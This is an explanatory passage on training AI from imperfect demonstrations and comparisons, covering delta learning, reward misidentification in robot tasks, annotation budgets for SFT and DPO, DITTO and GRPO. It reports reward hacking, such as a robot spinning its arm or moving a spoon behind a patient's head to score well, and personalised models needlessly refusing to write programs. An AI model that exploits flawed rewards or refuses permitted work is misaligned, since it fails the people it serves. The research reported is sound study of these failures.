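Geng and colleagues prove in a simple setting that this can work. The task is to sort points into two classes, and each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, from perfect at 0° to random guessing at 90°. The student learns to favour the labels of a teacher θ_c over those of a weaker teacher θ_r. On average, each step moves the student by a multiple of

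$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

Both teachers point partly in the true direction, the stronger one more so. Subtracting the weaker from the stronger therefore leaves a difference that points partly in the true direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are almost always nearly at right angles to the student's errors, so a small step along the difference does little harm. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

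The proof also requires training to stop in time. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. With further training, the student absorbs more of the teachers' errors, and its accuracy eventually approaches 57%, which is worse than either teacher. The language models gained much more than 0.2 points, so the setting explains why the effect exists better than it explains its size. Unlike this simple training rule, DPO slows down as the gap between the two responses widens, because its loss flattens.

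### Eighty-one bold sections

The brake was too weak in the test with bold sections. After training, the model put nearly every word of some responses in bold. Geng and colleagues had defined quality as the number of bold sections, so this counted as a success, even though someone who asked for a few bold headings would consider it a failure.

The comparisons could not have prevented the overshoot. Suppose a reader has an ideal number of sections and likes a response less the further it is from that number. The reader prefers three sections to two whether the ideal is 4, 10 or 100, so this preference shows only that the ideal is above 2.5. Imitation also overshot, though much less, when the examples were better than the model. Examples with nine sections led to responses with 24.6.

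The household robot's owner would have the same problem if she ranked demonstrations by speed. If she prefers a robot that carries a glass at 0.2 metres per second to one that carries it at 0.1, a reward that rises steadily with speed fits her answer, and the robot will carry the glass as fast as its motors allow.

### Learning the wrong cause

Besides going too far, an agent may follow the wrong feature. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). As in D-REX, they created trajectories of varying quality by adding noise to a policy, but they started from an expert and ranked the results by the true reward. The learned reward functions were trained on over 52,000 correct comparisons and ranked new pairs of the same kind very accurately, but the agents trained with them still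 failed.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the better examples brought the spoon closer. The learned reward rose as the spoon moved from the front of the patient's head towards the back. When the spoon is 5 centimetres in front of the mouth, its distance from the mouth and its position (how far in front of the mouth it is) are both 5, and reducing either one improves the feeding. The two measures differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. Ten centimetres behind it, the distance is 10 but the position is −10, so the learned reward was higher there than at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards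 the back of the patient's head.

In the reaching task, better examples happened to involve slightly faster joints, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45 points and successful reaching only 3. The training method had therefore succeeded in finding behaviour with a high learned reward, but the reward was wrong. A similar confusion can occur without reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so agents may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

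Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds helped in the reaching task. Errors in the comparisons made the learned behaviour worse, and accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the problem, since some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. T-REX had tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on the hopper, so the effect of errors seems to depend heavily on the task.

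Withholding information about the food from the reward network did even more damage. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising behaviour unlike the training examples, but this made the results worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty as well.

### When the direction can be trusted

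A ranking of poor examples can lead to good behaviour only if two conditions hold. The better examples must differ from the worse ones in something the person wants, and having more of it than any example shows must still be better. The spinning arm fails the first condition, and the 81 bold sections fail the second. In both cases, the agent's rankings matched nearly every comparison it had received.

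Chosen responses can also be better than rejected ones in most ways but worse in one. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is more capable than the 1.5B model but easier to trick into answering harmful requests. After training, the Tülu model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90 to 75, compared with 79 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. The chosen model's weakness cannot fully explain the drop, because favouring responses from Llama 3.2 3B over those from Llama 3.2 1B also lowered the score, to 82, even though the 3B model resists these tricks better. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets shared, were partly responsible.

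Comparisons that include the agent's new behaviour could reveal these problems, while more comparisons of the old examples would not. A reader could easily choose between a response with 81 bold sections and one with six, and that choice would put an upper limit on the ideal number. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, which allows this kind of correction, and Tien and colleagues recommend collecting feedback repeatedly for the same reason. As tested, T-REX, D-REX and delta learning set their rankings before training begins. Updating those rankings requires someone who can judge the new behaviour, which is better than anything in the examples if the method has worked.

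## Dividing an annotation budget when training language models

On a fixed annotation budget, a language model developer who buys more demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning can afford fewer comparisons for the preference tuning that usually follows.

### What each kind of training changes

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x), which it builds up word by word. If the three words of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.36. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example responses more likely by minimising

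$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the average runs over all the examples. The three-word reply adds 1.02 to the loss. It would add nothing if the model were certain to write it.

In the standard form of preference tuning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers first train a separate reward model on comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If y_w is the better response and y_l the worse one, direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead minimises

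$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_ref is the model before preference tuning, α is the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the noisy choice formula for two options with β = 1, except that α log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward.

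The substitution works because the model that best balances a reward r against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/α). Solving for r gives α log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. DPO can therefore change a model's behaviour without producing an explicit reward function, although anyone with the models from before and after training could calculate the implied reward.

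### A thousand training runs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, carried out over 1,000 training runs to find the best way to split a budget. The runs covered four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in versions that had been trained only to predict text.

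Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons worked best, often with most of the budget spent on comparisons. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. In three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Models trained on comparisons without any demonstrations did poorly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before comparisons improved results on mathematics tests by 15 to 20%.

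One test question shows what goes wrong. A pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Llama 3.1 8B answered this question differently after each kind of training.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "$200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the five dollars and gets $94 |
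| 10,000 comparisons | Rambling steps that repeat one line five times, with no final answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The untrained model often answers with a bare number, so writing out the steps is a large change. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly.

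A further reason may be that both responses in each mathematics pair came from a model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions, so both probably tended to have the right format. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and if they begin with the same words, those words cancel out of the loss. The comparisons could then teach the model which solutions were correct, but much less about how to set one out. Even the runs without demonstrations therefore depended on 1,000 of them, which the budget did not count.

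### What the answers cost

Counting examples ignores any difference in cost between a demonstration and a comparison. For the mathematics task, GPT-4o produced both, at $0.0023 per written solution and $0.0011 per judgement, a cost ratio of about 2:1. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons. In most other cases, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons.

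Human annotation is estimated to cost $0.50 to $1 per written response and $0.67 per comparison. At these rates, writing a response costs at most one and a half times as much as making a comparison, and may cost less. Long or specialised responses presumably cost more, but leading developers rarely publish what they pay.

The study has other limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, some of the data was synthetic, and GPT-4o judged the results for summaries and helpfulness. In mathematics, where the cold-start problem was most severe, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, so the advice to buy mostly comparisons is weakest there.

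The exact split may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters and looked for every split that came close to the best result. If a developer accepts 90% of the best score, the acceptable splits cover 55 to 75% of the possible range for most tasks. They found a similar pattern when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning based on automatic checks or a reward model. Making demonstrations up to ten times as expensive as comparisons generally widened the range of acceptable splits.

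This measure is somewhat generous because it compares scores rather than improvements. If a model scores 60 before training and 65 after the best training, 90% of the best score is 58.5, which the model already exceeds without training. More usefully, a small model can help choose the split for a larger one. Wang and colleagues tested five splits on the smallest model of a family and took the middle of the acceptable range. In 94% of cases, that split also came within 5% of the larger model's best score.

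### Paying people or paying for computation

A language model can also judge the comparisons. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a comparison judged by a person costs $1.30. A synthetic comparison, in which one model generates a conversation and another judges two possible responses, cost one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness.

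They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by having them imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. Spending the same amount on human data had little effect on helpfulness, but $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget tested.

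Small amounts of human data could make the model worse. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. Training on 230 human comparisons lowered this to 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to return to 41%. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data did not help, and was usually worse than spending it all on the better source.

The two kinds of data contained different responses, so the results partly reflect who wrote the responses and do not show that language models judge better than people. The results also depended heavily on the source of the human judgements. One dataset inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. In another, annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines, and results improved steadily as the budget grew.

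A language model also scored the final results. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts for each task and agreed with it 66 to 78% of the time. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

### Four emails against five hundred comparisons

These studies concern models trained to suit people in general. For someone who wants emails in their own style, a few demonstrations may be more useful than hundreds of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for adapting a model to one person's style from a few demonstrations.

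DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on fewer than ten examples of the person's writing. The model then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and the person's version is treated as better than each of them. The developer can generate as many of these comparisons as they want and train the model on them with DPO. The process repeats with new responses from the improved model. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the current model's, 20% compare it with an earlier version's, and 10% compare text from newer and older versions of the model.

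Most of these comparisons only make explicit what the person's demonstration already implied. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the demonstration, so it gives the model no examples of its own recurring behaviours to avoid.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on the writing of 20 authors, with seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. The researchers also asked 16 people to provide four example emails each and then choose between new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO and fine-tuning used Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The table shows how often each method beat the others.

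| Method | 20 authors | 16 users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4, user writes the prompt | – | 47% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 59% | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 56% |
| DITTO | 77% | 69% |

The users could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed nearly half of it. So their demonstrations were partly corrections, which are easier to produce than a text written from scratch.

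One of the researchers also judged 500 pairs of emails to compare the two kinds of feedback directly. When the original model wrote both emails, training on all 500 pairs did not bring it any closer to DITTO's results with four demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues explain that neither email resembled what the person would have written. When both options are far from the best one, choosing between them gives little information about it. The comparisons helped when a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations wrote the emails, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one person and the researchers did not select the pairs to be informative.

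The method depends on the person's text being better than the model's. That is nearly true by definition for personal style, but much less so for a mathematical proof or a computer program. As a side effect, the trained models often refused to write programs, but switching off the added parameters for such requests solved this.

Later methods need even less from the user. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) also treats the user's own texts as the preferred responses, but pairs each with whichever of several generated responses seems least like the user. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) puts examples in the prompt instead of training the model. It often beat DITTO by a wide margin, although one of the models may already have seen some of the test articles. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*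 (2026), a model learns from the user's replies alone. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original over 85% of the time.

### Learning to give any correct answer

There is also a theoretical case for demonstrations when a question has many correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give each answer as often as the demonstrator would, down to the choice of words, but a user needs only one correct answer. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this easier goal can be achieved even when matching the demonstrator is impossible.

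Suppose there are two hypotheses about which answers are correct. Under the strict one only 0 is correct, and under the lenient one both 0 and 1 are. The strict one is true, so every demonstration shows 0, which fits both hypotheses. A learner that only maximises the probability of the demonstrations may adopt the lenient hypothesis and answer 1 to a new question. A real neural network would probably continue the pattern of zeros, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

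Joshi and colleagues instead use a weighted vote. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 and adds its weight to every answer that is correct under it. The learner gives the answer with the highest total weight. In the example, this is 0, because it is correct under both hypotheses. The learner then receives a correct demonstration. It discards every hypothesis under which the demonstration is wrong, and doubles the weight of those under which the demonstration is correct but the learner's own answer is wrong.

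This limits the number of mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner when it makes one. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so discarding removes at least as much weight as doubling adds, and the total weight never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true hypothesis, which can't exceed the total. With N hypotheses, the learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million hypotheses. If the questions come at random from a fixed source, a few thousand demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of answers to new questions are wrong.

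The learner needs only an answer that would be good under the remaining hypotheses, so it doesn't have to identify the true one or learn how to rank two wrong answers.

The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is on a known, finite list. It ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the learner needs more examples if the demonstrator makes mistakes. The list is the main obstacle in practice. If it contained every possible setting of a neural network with 8 billion parameters, the formula would require tens of trillions of demonstrations, and the learner would have to store a weight for every setting. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

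Some practical methods take a similar approach, learning an explicit reward function from expert demonstrations, which are usually used only for imitation. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a small classifier to distinguish expert demonstrations from the model's own responses, using a few interpretable features, and then use the classifier as a reward function. Training on this reward improved models both with and without earlier supervised fine-tuning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for reasoning from expert solutions, without comparisons or automatic checks. Neither method comes with Joshi and colleagues' guarantee.

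### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can judge each response, for example by checking whether a number is right or whether code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Mellum 2, a family of language models, began with supervised fine-tuning and finished with reinforcement learning on such checks. They decided against rewards learned from human feedback because a program could verify the answer to every prompt in that final stage, and errors in a learned reward model could have distorted the training.

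Their training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which compares a model's attempts with one another. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each attempt's score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward from the check. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two score 1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. In effect, the program compares imperfect attempts without anyone showing the best one.

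If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, which is another version of the cold-start problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in any of the eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a model learning to use a search tool. At first all its queries had the wrong format, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could produce queries worth grading, and the same reward began to work.

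The guide adds that developers often skip preference tuning for tasks with checkable answers. However, they usually start from a model that someone else has already trained to follow instructions, and that training may well have included comparisons. Mellum 2 is only one example, and its final stage used only checkable prompts, so it does not show how the makers of general-purpose assistants divide their budgets.

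People still have to write automatic checks. An automatic check is a hand-written reward function, like the rule for winning at chess, and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. For example, a check that tests only the final number will reward a lucky guess as much as a sound solution.

Developers still need comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes AI judges as scalable but liable to pass on their own biases. Because AI judges cost so much less than human annotators, human comparisons may be most useful for testing the judges. Banerjee and colleagues checked 50 verdicts per task, which is too few for this because an agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 800 comparisons, costing roughly $1,000 at their price.
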